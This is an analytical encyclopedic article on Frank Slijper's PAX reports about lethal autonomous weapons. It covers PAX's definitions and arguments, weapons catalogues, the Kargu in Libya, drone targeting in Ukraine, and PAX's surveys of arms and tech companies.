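# Frank Slijper's PAX reports on autonomous weapons and the arms industry

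## Who Frank Slijper is and what PAX means by an autonomous weapon

Frank Slijper (born 1970) is an economist who leads work on the arms trade at PAX, a peace organisation in Utrecht, the Netherlands. From 2017 to 2019 he wrote, alone or with colleagues, several PAX reports on lethal autonomous weapons, popularly called "killer robots", which can select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control. The reports cover weapons on the market or in development and the companies behind them. Throughout, Slijper and his colleagues are concerned with how much of the decision to kill is still made by a person. PAX wants an international treaty to guarantee that a person makes that decision. In 2013 it helped found Stop Killer Robots, then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for such a treaty.

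### From arms exports to killer robots

Slijper graduated in international economic relations in 1993. According to the author's note in his *From Venus to Mars* (2008), he specialised in Dutch military procurement and in offsets, deals in which a foreign arms seller supports the buyer country's defence industry. By 2008 he worked at Campagne tegen Wapenhandel, the Dutch Campaign against Arms Trade, and he was still there when he published *Guns, Debt and Corruption* (2013), a study of how weapons purchases deepened the debt crises in Greece and Spain. The group now calls itself Stop Wapenhandel. According to its *Information in English on this website*, individual supporters and small foundations fund the group, and it campaigns against arms exports and against the banks and pension funds that finance the arms industry.

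His other subjects in those years included arms-industry lobbying in Brussels and the Dutch link to the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. The 2008 study comes closest to the later work on robots. It dealt with satellites as a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. Slijper said in Stop Wapenhandel's *Report reveals* (2008) that Europe's space policy was undergoing a "creeping militarisation" disguised by the dual-use label. A decade later, he and his colleagues were similarly suspicious of artificial intelligence (AI) from civilian tech companies.

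Slijper is PAX's project leader for the arms trade. The project monitors Dutch arms exports and works for strict application of the Arms Trade Treaty, according to PAX's *Arms Trade* page. OneWorld's short biography, *Frank Slijper*, adds that he lobbies governments, the European Union and the United Nations on PAX's behalf. Clingendael Spectator's *Daan Kayser* page lists a colleague, Daan Kayser, as PAX's project leader on autonomous weapons. This division of labour helps to explain the form of Slijper's reports. His 2017 paper goes through weapons one at a time and names the maker and known buyers of each, much as an arms-export researcher would.

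### Who wrote what

That paper, *Where to draw the line* (2017), lists Slijper as its only author. PAX commissioned Armament Research Services, a technical intelligence consultancy, to review the paper's technical basis.

PAX then began Reprogramming War, a series of four reports that each cover one group of possible contributors to autonomous weapons. Slijper, Alice Beck and Kayser wrote the first, *State of AI* (2019), on seven states with large military AI programmes. It was published in April. In August, they and Maaike Beenes published *Don’t be evil?*, on the tech sector. Slijper alone wrote *Slippery Slope* (2019), on arms producers, which was published in November. Beck, Beenes and Kayser wrote the last report, *Conflicted intelligence* (2020), on universities. They thank Slijper in it, but he is not an author.

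Slijper worked on four reports on the subject, two of them as sole author. Outside accounts name different lead authors for the other two. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ called Slijper the lead author of *Don't Be Evil?*, while the Future of Life Institute, a US organisation that campaigns on AI risk, called Kayser the lead author of *State of AI*, where Slijper's name comes first. Kayser was clearly central to the series, since even *Slippery Slope* lists him as the contact for readers' questions. Slijper and colleagues state on the first page that the project aims to dissuade the private sector from contributing to these weapons, and PAX never presented it as neutral research.

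### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

PAX's definition depends on "meaningful human control", which means that a person, not an algorithm, effectively decides which target to attack and whether to attack it. In 2017 Slijper applied this to a weapon's "critical functions", chiefly identifying a target, selecting it and applying force to it. He defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can use sensors, AI or both to operate without meaningful human control over those functions. He called weapons "automated" if machinery assists but a person retains control, and acknowledged that there was no formal agreement on the distinction. Manufacturers blurred it further by using the two words loosely. In *Slippery Slope*, Slijper noted that companies that once advertised autonomy had since started adding "human in the loop" to their product descriptions.

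The 2019 reports use the shorter formula about selecting and attacking individual targets, but not consistently. The opening page of *Slippery Slope* describes weapons that could kill "without any direct human involvement", and the introduction describes weapons that attack "without human intervention". A manufacturer could more easily keep a weapon outside these descriptions than outside the formula. If a system picks a target and gives an operator two seconds to press a button, a human has intervened, so neither phrase covers the system. PAX's formula gives no threshold for deciding whether two seconds amount to *meaningful* control.

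Military vocabulary does not supply one either. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can stop one. Both terms describe the person's role but indicate little about how much that person knows or how long they have to think. Slijper and colleagues report that the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it does not define, and that a spokesperson advised against describing the directive as a human-in-the-loop requirement.

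PAX deliberately leaves much military AI out of its definition of an autonomous weapon. Slijper writes that autonomous take-off and landing, navigation and refuelling are not necessarily problematic. The definition therefore excludes a robot vehicle that steers itself around obstacles while a soldier aims and fires its gun. It also excludes software that sorts drone footage for human analysts, as the Pentagon's Project Maven did. The reports still discuss plenty of such technology, including Maven, because Slijper sees a continuum from simple automation to full autonomy, along which the human role shrinks by small steps. This is the slope in his title, and he wants states to draw a line before full autonomy. A company can thus appear in the reports without making anything that meets the definition.

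Loitering munitions show how hard it is to decide which weapons count as autonomous. These are flying weapons that circle over an area until a target appears, then destroy themselves in striking it. The definition Slijper quoted in 2017 presents the waiting time as an advantage for the operator, who can watch through the camera and decide when and what to strike. Two years later, he took nearly the opposite view in an interview for C4ISRNET's *We are on the verge of a no-win AI arms race, warns NGO*. He compared a missile that hits its target five minutes after launch with a loitering munition that stays up for two days before selecting one. Civilians may arrive during those two days without the weapon recognising them as civilians, and he considered human control so long before the strike too weak for the laws of war. The two views are compatible if the data link is taken into account, because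 hours in the air give a person more time to judge when there is live video but separate the person's decision from the explosion when there is none.

PAX has since broadened its definition. Its *Killer Robots* page defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor inputs instead of direct human inputs, so that the user does not know exactly where and when the attack will happen. PAX would ban only those without meaningful human control and regulate the rest. The broader definition includes some older weapons, such as the Patriot missile-defence system, which entered US Army service in 1984 and has an automatic engagement mode.

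Simmons-Edler, Dong, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, consider only lethal autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. PAX's test instead concerns the person's role, so a crude weapon that fires whenever a sensor trips, with no AI in it, could fall under PAX's proposed ban but outside their category.

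### The moral case

Slijper wrote that PAX's overarching objection was ethical, because a machine should never make life-or-death decisions. He said that letting it do so violates human dignity and outsources morality. The reasoning seems to be that no one may be killed unless someone has first judged that this particular person may be killed, and that running a program doesn't count as making that judgment.

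The natural reply is that weapons should be judged by how many people they kill. C4ISRNET reported that in April 2019 the Pentagon's general counsel told a hearing of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department on technology, that AI could make weapons more precise and more ethical. If that is true, a rule that keeps humans in charge means more civilians die for the sake of a principle. It is hard to see how that principle helps people whom an exhausted gunner kills by mistake.

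Test results can't settle this argument, because PAX's objection would apply equally to a machine that never erred. This makes it the most durable of the three arguments, but PAX defends it the least, and the reports mostly just state the premise. Slijper cites an Ipsos poll in 26 countries in which 61 per cent of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but a poll can only show that many people share the intuition.

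### The legal case

International humanitarian law, the law of war, requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants (distinction) and to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality). PAX doubts that a machine can apply either rule. It is also concerned that it is unclear who would be accountable if an autonomous weapon killed someone unlawfully.

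Over the years, PAX has become more confident that autonomous weapons would not comply with the law, but its published reasoning has not strengthened as much. In 2017 Slijper treated compliance as an open question. In April 2019 he and his colleagues judged it "unlikely". On its current page, PAX says experts agree that using these weapons without meaningful human control does not meet the law's requirements.

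The US government takes nearly the opposite view. At the UN in April 2018, it argued that advances in autonomy and machine learning can improve compliance with distinction and proportionality and reduce the risk to civilians. Slijper and colleagues quote this statement in fairness to the other side. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known version of the argument. He says soldiers commit crimes and make mistakes out of fear, anger and the wish to survive, while a robot has no life to protect and so can hold its fire until it has confirmed the target.

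This is a serious argument, and on distinction it may well be right for some targets, since a good sensor could see better than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier. It is weaker on proportionality, because seeing clearly does not settle how to weigh lives against military advantage. The Pentagon's pitch also conflated two kinds of accuracy that an observer quoted by C4ISRNET distinguished: hitting the target and correctly identifying it as lawful. Most of the promised benefit is available with a person still in charge, for example from a system that warns the gunner that the figure in the doorway is a child. The American statement supports that kind of help, and PAX's definition permits it. To justify removing the person, the argument's defenders have to show that human control itself makes the outcome worse.

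The strongest reply on accountability comes from BAE Systems, the British arms company, which told Slijper that armed forces give up neither command nor responsibility when they use autonomous systems. A commander who releases a weapon remains responsible for it, as with artillery. In the same answer, BAE supported "human input" over the use of force, and Slijper observed that "input" suggests a more distant and limited role than "control". His point is a good one, because a commander's responsibility is much harder to enforce than to assert when the weapon chose a target that the commander could not have foreseen.

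### The security case

The third argument concerns the harm that could follow when many states and groups own such weapons. Slijper argues that attacks that risk no soldiers and leave no clear trace could lower the threshold for going to war. Algorithms on opposing sides could react to each other faster than people can intervene, escalating a skirmish before anyone decides to. The weapons could also spread widely because, unlike nuclear arms, they don't require hard-to-obtain raw materials. He quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who called them "potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction" because a few people could launch any number of them.

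Slijper had already made the claim about thresholds in *From Venus to Mars*, where he wrote that satellite-guided missiles and shells lower the threshold to opening fire. In both places he presents this as a plausible mechanism but cites no cases in which it demonstrably happened.

*Slippery Slope* fairly presents the advantages militaries see in the same features: faster reactions, fewer troops exposed to fire, and the ability to operate where an enemy makes remote control impossible. Slijper and colleagues also record a broader argument made in 2016 by Bob Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, that AI and autonomy would strengthen conventional deterrence. If he was right, the weapons would make war less likely. Neither side has much evidence yet about the net effect, but PAX has the stronger argument about accidents between two fast automated forces, because deterrence doesn't address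 them.

Cheap parts and ordinary software make autonomous weapons easy to spread and would make a ban hard to police. Slijper's answer in the C4ISRNET interview was that arms treaties attach a stigma to a weapon even when some states refuse to join. The interviewer pointed to landmines and cluster munitions, where treaties changed the behaviour of countries that never signed. But a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than one on cluster bombs, which an inspector can photograph. Slijper himself describes a Lockheed Martin experiment with "dialable autonomy", in which the operator can fly an aircraft directly or let it work out how to complete the mission and ask for clearance, and the aircraft looks the same from the outside at every setting.

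## Evidence from weapons in use and in development

Slijper's claim that people are losing control over weapons rests mainly on two catalogues of products. *Where to Draw the Line* has entries on 25 machines. Chapter 2 of *Slippery Slope* covers many more, grouped by manufacturer and type.

### How Slijper compiled the catalogues

Each entry in the 2017 paper describes a machine and what its maker has automated. Slijper took most of the technical detail from manufacturers' brochures and websites, and some from the military press. His list of buyers for the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, comes from the arms-transfer database of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Two of the machines, a Chinese laser that kills mosquitoes and an Australian underwater robot that gives starfish a lethal injection, aren't weapons of war. Slijper included them to show how easily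 targeting technology spreads between civilian and military uses. The mosquito laser had appeared at a Polish arms fair.

The paper has no closing chapter. Its main conclusion, that the human role is shrinking and states should set a limit, is in the introduction.

In *Slippery Slope*, Slijper began with the five largest arms producers (Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems) and then turned to drones, ground vehicles and vessels. The new element was the technology's spread beyond the United States and Israel, which had long dominated the market. By 2019, companies from China, Russia, Turkey and South Korea had entered it. He also added a section on swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, and asked how one person could control what each drone does. Loitering munitions worried him most, and he described them as "just one step away from operating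 without meaningful human control".

A catalogue like this can establish that a weapon exists and how its maker describes it. It is weaker evidence of a trend, because Slijper chose entries that had the features he was looking for. He writes that the number of producers and types of loitering munition had risen "exponentially" in ten years, but he gives no yearly count. The method is respectable, and academics later used a similar one. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) documents the development and use of 24 loitering munitions.

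Manufacturers' figures need checking too. The 2017 entry on the American Switchblade gives a flight time of ten minutes and a maximum range of 50 kilometres, so a munition 60 centimetres long would have to average 300 kilometres an hour. The figure remained after a technical review by Armament Research Services. *Slippery Slope* gives 15 minutes and 10 kilometres, which is much more plausible.

The larger difficulty is that sales language is an unreliable guide to how autonomous a weapon is. The Polish company WB Group advertised its Warmate munition as a "fully autonomous solution" whose operator "has full control". Lockheed Martin called its LRASM anti-ship missile autonomous until 2014, while the Pentagon insisted that it was only semi-autonomous. How the missile selects targets is classified. Companies also added "human in the loop" to their descriptions once the public debate began,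 so a change in a brochure doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the weapon.

In both reports, Slijper declines to draw conclusions from the perceived level of human control in the products he describes. Yet one page after that caveat in *Slippery Slope*, he writes that it is "beyond question" that weapons have become more autonomous in a range of functions. He presumably meant to withhold judgement on individual products but not on the general trend. The trend consists of those products, though, so the uncertainty about them also applies to the trend.

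### Six weapons, function by function

The word "autonomous" is more useful when it refers to a particular task. The table below applies it this way to three loitering munitions from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a British missile, a Turkish loitering munition and an Estonian ground vehicle. It draws on Slijper's two reports and, for the Mini Harpy, on a later PAX report, *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023).

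| Weapon | Moving | Finding | Selecting | Attacking | Aborting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Machine, for up to nine hours | Machine, by radar signals | Machine | Machine | No such function described |
| Harop | Machine, for up to six hours | Machine and operator | Operator in the loop | Operator in the loop | Operator |
| Mini Harpy | Machine, for up to two hours | Machine, by radar signals and camera | Operator approves from live video; IAI also advertises a "fully autonomous" mode | Machine, within seconds | Operator, at any stage |
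| Dual-Mode Brimstone | Machine, once launched | Machine, within an assigned area | Machine, by preset target type | Machine | None once launched, according to SIPRI |
| Kargu | Machine or operator | Machine vision, by the maker's account | Unclear | Machine or operator | Operator, by the maker's account |
| THeMIS | Soldiers by remote control; self-driving between waypoints in development | Soldiers | Soldiers | Soldiers | Soldiers |

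Harpy, the oldest of the three IAI weapons, gives people the least control. It dates from the 1980s and attacks radar stations, whose crews often switch them off to avoid detection, so it has to wait in the air until one comes back on. Harop added an operator and a way to call off the attack. Mini Harpy combines the sensors of both and lets the operator call off the attack at any point, but IAI also advertises that it destroys a target within seconds of its appearance, which leaves little time to intervene. Kayser and Pletsch could not establish what Mini Harpy's "fully autonomous" mode would involve.

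Brimstone is a missile that does not loiter for long, but it does more of its own target selection than most of the drones. SIPRI called it the only guided munition in service that selected its own targets. That description fits its radar-guided mode, but it also has a laser-guided mode in which a person marks the exact target, so the missile is a less extreme case than its row in the table suggests.

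Slijper opens *Slippery Slope* with the Kargu, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. He quotes STM's claim that it can "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of target coordinates" and *New Scientist*'s conclusion that it would find, track and kill people without human intervention. STM's claim doesn't prove that conclusion, because someone who enters coordinates has already chosen where to strike, while a drone that finds people itself chooses whom to strike. But STM was also adding facial recognition, which a weapon that only flew to a coordinate wouldn't need, so *New Scientist* may have been right about what STM was working towards.

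Milrem, which makes the THeMIS vehicle, told PAX that only the vehicle's movement is autonomous. In 2019 it took two soldiers to operate, from no more than 100 metres away. On its own, the THeMIS cannot select targets and is clearly not an autonomous weapon. But other companies supply its guns and missiles, and that year the missile maker MBDA unveiled a plan to fit it with six Brimstone missiles, which can select targets. Rating products one at a time, as a catalogue does, misses combinations like this.

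### The slippery-slope argument

Slijper never sets out his argument in steps, but it has four:

1. Makers automate a weapon's functions one at a time, so the person's share of the work shrinks gradually.
2. Once a machine can identify a target, letting it destroy the target is a small technical step.
3. Armies and companies that take this step gain an advantage over rivals that don't.
4. Without a new international rule, some of them will take it, and people will lose control over the use of force.

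Slijper hedges his claims appropriately. He writes of a "substantial risk" and of what arms races will "likely" do, so one weapon that stopped partway to autonomy wouldn't refute him. Several weapons moving away from autonomy would count against him, and his own catalogues contain some.

The clearest case is the IAI family, whose later models give the operator more control. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, originally had no manual functions but now needs a person's input before it can shoot. The US Navy abandoned its programme for a carrier-based strike drone and replaced it with Boeing's MQ-25, a tanker drone. Slijper replies that the tanker "could still evolve into a weaponised version". That is possible, but if replacing a strike drone with a tanker still counts as a step down the slippery slope, nearly any development could count as one.

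Some weapons have operated without full human control for decades. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy paper, lists the Phalanx naval gun, the Patriot and Harpy-class munitions among those that can select and engage targets without a person triggering each shot. Slijper grants that some of the systems he describes were used for years "without causing major legal or ethical issues". If full autonomy were as disastrous as the slippery-slope argument assumes, it should have caused more trouble by now.

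PAX gave its best answer four years later, when Kayser and Pletsch explained that the early systems caused few concerns because they stayed in one place, had their users beside them and fired at simple targets such as incoming missiles. Users therefore knew roughly where force would fall and could switch the system off. Newer weapons roam and recognise many kinds of target. On this account, the danger depends more on the area, time and range of targets that a person hands over to the machine than on the number of automated functions. This argument is better than the original because it explains why a Phalanx is tolerable and a roaming drone with the same functions may not be, and because it doesn't depend on weapons having developed in a single direction.

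Bode and Watts (2023) argue that existing loitering munitions have already set problematic precedents for human control. An article in E-International Relations likewise argues that the way people and machines work together is compromising human control without removing the human. If they are right, the operator's judgement could count for less and less.

The claim about the small technical step is half true. Kayser and Pletsch agree that makers could easily remove human approval from most current weapons, and as far as the software goes, this is surely correct. But the person who approves an attack also catches the machine's mistakes, and building a machine that doesn't need that check is much harder. In one test that Kayser and Pletsch describe, marines evaded a recognition system by hiding in boxes and turning somersaults. This difference in difficulty makes Slijper's warning more serious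 in one way, since an army can remove human approval long before the recognition is good enough.

The evidence from 2019 on whether competition favours autonomous weapons is mixed. Some buyers paid for human control. The chief executive of the Australian company DefendTex said its Drone 40 would never attack without human confirmation because the country's defence ministry had very strict rules. UVision, an Israeli maker, advertised its "man in the loop" as a way to reduce collateral damage. But this control depends on a working radio link, and where an enemy cuts that link, a weapon that can complete an attack without an operator has an advantage.

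### The Kargu in Libya

*Slippery Slope* came out in November 2019. The following March, forces of Libya's UN-backed government drove Khalifa Haftar's troops away from Tripoli with Turkish help. A UN panel of experts reported a year later that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel named the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the Red Cross, reprints the passage and an article from The Verge about the dispute that followed.

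The panel attributed the attacks to remotely piloted aircraft *or* autonomous weapons and didn't state that anyone died in an attack without human supervision, but news outlets took the passage as describing the first time robots had hunted people on their own. Aviation Week reported that a footnote attributes the claim to a single confidential source. Zak Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the report "heavily implies" that machine learning picked the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 can be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

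The Turkish side denied it. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike, the EurAsian Times reported. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied it but conceded in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." All parties agreed that the Kargu could probably do what Slijper feared, but they disputed whether anyone had used it that way. McDonald reads the evidence better, but Kallenborn made the more important observation that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether it is used autonomously or manually.

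Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thought the argument about a first robot killing was beside the point. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argued that the law does not require human judgement at the moment of attack. He wrote that a commander can comply by sending the drone only where no civilians are expected, and asked why that would be less humane than using long-range artillery. His argument is weaker, as he acknowledges, for soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, because the law protects them and a camera may not recognise them. Haftar's men were retreating, so this was a real possibility. Kayser and Pletsch also want limits on where and for how long such weapons operate. Their main disagreement with Nasu is over targeting people, which they would prohibit altogether.

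STM has since described the Kargu's autonomy more openly. In a 2025 press release, it called a version of the Kargu "fully autonomous" and then described a test strike "under operator control". In May 2026, 20 Kargus with live anti-personnel warheads attacked targets in a Turkish military exercise under a single operator. STM (2026) quotes Güleryüz on "the fully autonomous destruction of targets", five years after he had stressed the operator's role in pressing the button. The release also describes the targets as "designated", so it is unclear how much of the target selection the swarm did itself. STM reports exports to 15 countries, which shows that the weapon Slijper had picked went on to find buyers abroad.

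### Ukraine

Slijper had also listed the Switchblade and the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition first shown in June 2019. By 2023, Ukraine was using the Switchblade and Russia was using the Lancet in the war in Ukraine. Early that year, Ukrainian forces captured a Lancet containing an Nvidia processor suited to onboard image recognition. Kayser and Pletsch consulted an AI scientist, who said that an autonomous weapon would need such a processor, but that having one doesn't make the drone an autonomous weapon, since the processor could just as well be used for navigation.

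For the next two years most good evidence pointed to partial automation. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, described a race between Russia and Ukraine to automate targeting, but judged that the revolution had not arrived as of June 2025. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* similarly found that AI improved certain functions without making whole systems autonomous. It also found that Ukraine's military used "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned", so the word is used loosely at the front as well as in sales material.

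Terminal guidance was the function that spread. The operator picks a target, and software steers the drone through the last stretch even if jamming cuts the link. The Decoder, summarising the CSIS research, reports that this raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and that one company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. According to Trench Art, small Ukrainian drones got AI targeting on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026.

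In the terms of the table, terminal guidance leaves selection to a person and the attack to the machine. This division dates back to at least 1945, when, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), the US Navy used a glide bomb that homed in on ships by radar after an operator had chosen the target. When jamming cuts the link, the operator can no longer abort the attack. Terminal guidance probably doesn't cross PAX's line, because a person still selects the target moments before impact. But it confirms Slijper's claim about competition more strongly than anything in his own reports, because a cheap module that lets an army use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine is very hard to refuse.

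In June, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relayed a *New Scientist* report that a Ukrainian manufacturer had confirmed a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. According to the company, ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died with no human in the loop. The company has a commercial interest in the claim, but its account is a more direct admission than anything from Libya. It described the test as a one-off. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

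The other case is a small winged Russian drone that flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, hit a wall, and killed three civilians with its debris. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which draws on *The New York Times*, reports that Ukrainian investigators who examined this wreck and others believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the wreckage held an Nvidia module and unencrypted object-recognition code.

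As a party to the war, Ukraine has reasons to publicise such a finding. But code recovered from a wreck is much better evidence than one confidential source, and this is the strongest evidence so far that an army has used in combat the kind of weapon Slijper warned about. Investigators may not often find such evidence. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, and a maker who encrypts the software would prevent investigators from reading the kind of code found in this drone.

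The two cases also bear on Slijper's claim that only a new international rule can stop the slide toward autonomous weapons. Ukraine had the technology and a strong military motive to use it, but its national rule has apparently kept autonomous final targeting out of general use, which is more restraint than his claim would lead one to expect. However, the rule binds only Ukraine, and if Ukrainian investigators are right, Russia has already used autonomous final targeting.

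## Surveys asking companies where they draw the line

Brochures describe what a weapon can do but seldom what its maker would refuse to build, so in 2019 Slijper and his colleagues asked the companies. They wrote to 50 technology companies for *Don't be evil?* and to 50 arms producers for *Slippery Slope*. They rated every company, including those that never replied, as "best practice", "medium concern" or "high concern".

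### How PAX chose and rated the companies

PAX asked the tech companies, which came from 12 countries, about their current activities and their policies on lethal autonomous weapons. According to PAX's press statement *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, the companies worked in big tech, hardware, AI software and system integration, pattern recognition, autonomous and swarming aircraft, or ground robots.

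To choose arms producers, Slijper started with the 12 companies that both SIPRI and the trade paper Defense News ranked among the world's 20 largest. He then added lower-ranked companies that were active in unmanned systems and increasingly autonomous weapons, and about a dozen smaller makers of niche products. Roughly three-quarters of the sample were therefore included because they already did this kind of work, so the share of bad ratings is weak evidence about the arms industry as a whole.

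PAX asked the arms producers whether they were currently researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or key components of them. They could answer "yes", "no" or "prefer not to answer". It also asked whether they had a position or policy to ensure that their work did not contribute to such weapons and, if not, why not. The questionnaire defined the weapons by their lack of "meaningful human control" but did not define that phrase, so each company could answer by its own standard. None of the companies that answered admitted to working on such weapons or their key components.

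PAX applied three criteria in each survey. Two were the same: whether a company developed technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, and whether it had committed itself not to contribute to them. The remaining criterion for tech companies was whether they worked on relevant military projects. That would have been pointless for arms producers, so Slijper asked instead whether they worked on increasingly autonomous weapons. The ratings followed these rules:

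| Rating | Rule for tech companies | Number | Rule for arms producers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Has clearly committed to keeping its technology out of lethal autonomous weapons | 7 | Explains in its reply how it ensures human control | 4 |
| Medium concern | Does relevant military work but denies working on lethal autonomous weapons; *or* has no known military work of this kind and gave no meaningful answer | 22 | Works on relevant autonomous weapons technology and explains in its reply how it ensures human control; *or* has no known work of this kind and did not reply | 16 |
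| High concern | Develops relevant technology, works on military projects and has made no commitment | 21 | Works on relevant autonomous weapons technology and gave no meaningful reply | 30 |

Taken literally, the rules for rating arms producers overlap, because a company that works on relevant technology and explains how it keeps humans in control qualifies for both best practice and medium concern. Slijper's summary partly resolves this by reserving best practice for companies with a "clearly framed position or policy" on keeping a human in the loop. The rating of a company that answered therefore depended on how clear he found its answer, and he gives no scale for judging clarity.

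### Who answered

Eleven of the 50 arms producers replied, and eight of those answered the questions. Six of the eight were European. The other two were Northrop Grumman, the only one of the 16 US companies to reply, and ST Engineering of Singapore. PAX's press statement on the tech survey gives the ratings but no response rate.

Slijper notes that his e-mails to the Chinese companies CASC and NORINCO bounced and that neither had a contact form on its website, which explains some of the missing replies. He still rated CASC as high concern, a rating he defines partly by the lack of a meaningful response, although the company may never have seen the questions. Two other Chinese companies, AVIC and Yunzhou, had working addresses but didn't reply.

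Most of the medium ratings also went to companies that did not answer. Eight companies answered, and Slijper rated four of them best practice: Leonardo of Italy, Milrem of Estonia, QinetiQ of Britain and Arquus, a French subsidiary of Volvo that makes armoured vehicles. The other four were BAE Systems, Northrop Grumman, Thales and ST Engineering, so at most four of the 16 medium ratings were based on answers. The remaining 12 or more went to companies that, as far as Slijper knew, did no relevant work on autonomous weapons.

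Those 12 medium ratings seem inconsistent with the way Slijper chose the sample. Of the 12 companies he picked for size alone, four answered and three more (Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon) were rated high concern. That leaves only five that could be among the companies rated medium concern that didn't answer. At least seven of that group must therefore have entered the survey because of their work on unmanned systems, autonomous weapons or related niche products. His table also gives examples of "autonomous systems" for 49 of the 50 companies. Presumably he was separating weapons from unarmed machines such as underwater survey vehicles, but he doesn't explain where he drew that line.

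### What the arms producers answered

QinetiQ gave the most substantial answer. Its ethics committee had written a policy, approved at main board level, that prohibits developing any system that can fire a weapon without human intervention. The company applied this policy to its armed Titan Strike ground robot, for which only trained military personnel may decide on targets and firing. Arquus was nearly as clear, telling Slijper that a weapon should always be under "meaningful human control", PAX's own phrase, and should never open fire autonomously.

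Milrem said it wanted human control over all defence systems and always chose partners who shared its values. Those partners included Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, which test-fired anti-tank missiles from a modified Milrem vehicle in September 2019. Slijper rated both as high concern because he could find no clear policy at either. Milrem may have had private assurances, but its answer shows that a company's own policy does little to guarantee human control when other companies supply the weapons.

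Leonardo's best-practice rating is the most generous of the four. The company accepted human-in-the-loop control but also human-on-the-loop control, in which a person only supervises the weapon. Supervision alone does not meet the standard in Slijper's own summary. In much of the rest of its answer, Leonardo promised to respect distinction and proportionality, which the law of war already requires.

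Northrop Grumman denied developing weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It admitted that it had no specific policy on the subject and pointed to its general human rights policy. Under Slijper's approach, that admission kept the company out of the top group.

BAE Systems gave Slijper a weaker answer than it had given before. In 2018 it told Facing Finance, a German campaign group, that there should always be a "human in the loop" for key decisions, including the use of lethal force. Its chairman, Roger Carr, had called autonomous weapons "fundamentally wrong". In 2019 the company told Slijper only that it supported its customers' view that the use of force needs "human input", which he considered weaker than "control". If BAE had sent him its 2018 letter, the company might well have been rated best practice.

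Thales's survey reply was also weaker than its public position. Its chief executive, Patrice Caine, told journalists in January 2019 that it was "not that difficult to say no to killer robots". The company's reply to PAX instead promoted its "TrUE AI" initiative, short for transparent, understandable and ethical, and promised an ethics charter. Thales said humans would always remain in control, but did not specify what they would control. ST Engineering denied making lethal autonomous weapons and said it obeyed Singapore's laws, UN sanctions and the treaties Singapore had signed, but no treaty banned these weapons.

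Two Israeli companies replied but did not answer the survey questions. IAI declined to take part, and Elbit said it could not provide more than its public information. Slijper rated both as high concern.

### What the tech companies answered

Google published AI principles in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven. The principles ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector*, a PAX blog post on good examples, quotes Google as saying that it had also set up a formal review process and carried out more than 100 reviews of projects, products and deals. Most companies could not show as much. But the principle depends on a technology's main purpose, and general object-recognition software isn't made to injure anyone, even if a customer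 later installs it in an armed drone.

VisionLabs, a Russian company, told PAX that its contracts prohibit military use and that it monitors what its partners build. SoftBank, the Japanese owner of Boston Dynamics, said it had no weapons business and did not intend to develop technology that could be used for military purposes. Animal Dynamics, a British company, said its charter and its relationship with Oxford University prevented it from weaponising its products. But its chief executive, Alex Caccia, thought it was futile to try to halt the technical development of autonomy and wanted governments to legislate against harmful uses.

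Several of these promises go further than PAX asked, since PAX does not object to all military AI. They are also easier to make. SoftBank had no weapons business, so it gave up little by renouncing killer robots, whereas QinetiQ makes armed robots and its policy limits what it can sell.

Microsoft and Amazon made no such commitment, and PAX rated both as high concern. PAX wrote in its press statement that they "won't say" whether they are building lethal autonomous weapons. AerialX, Anduril, Palantir and Clarifai, a US company that makes image-recognition software, are among the companies that PAX says work on relevant technology and did not reply to "numerous requests to clearly define their position".

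### What a rating measures

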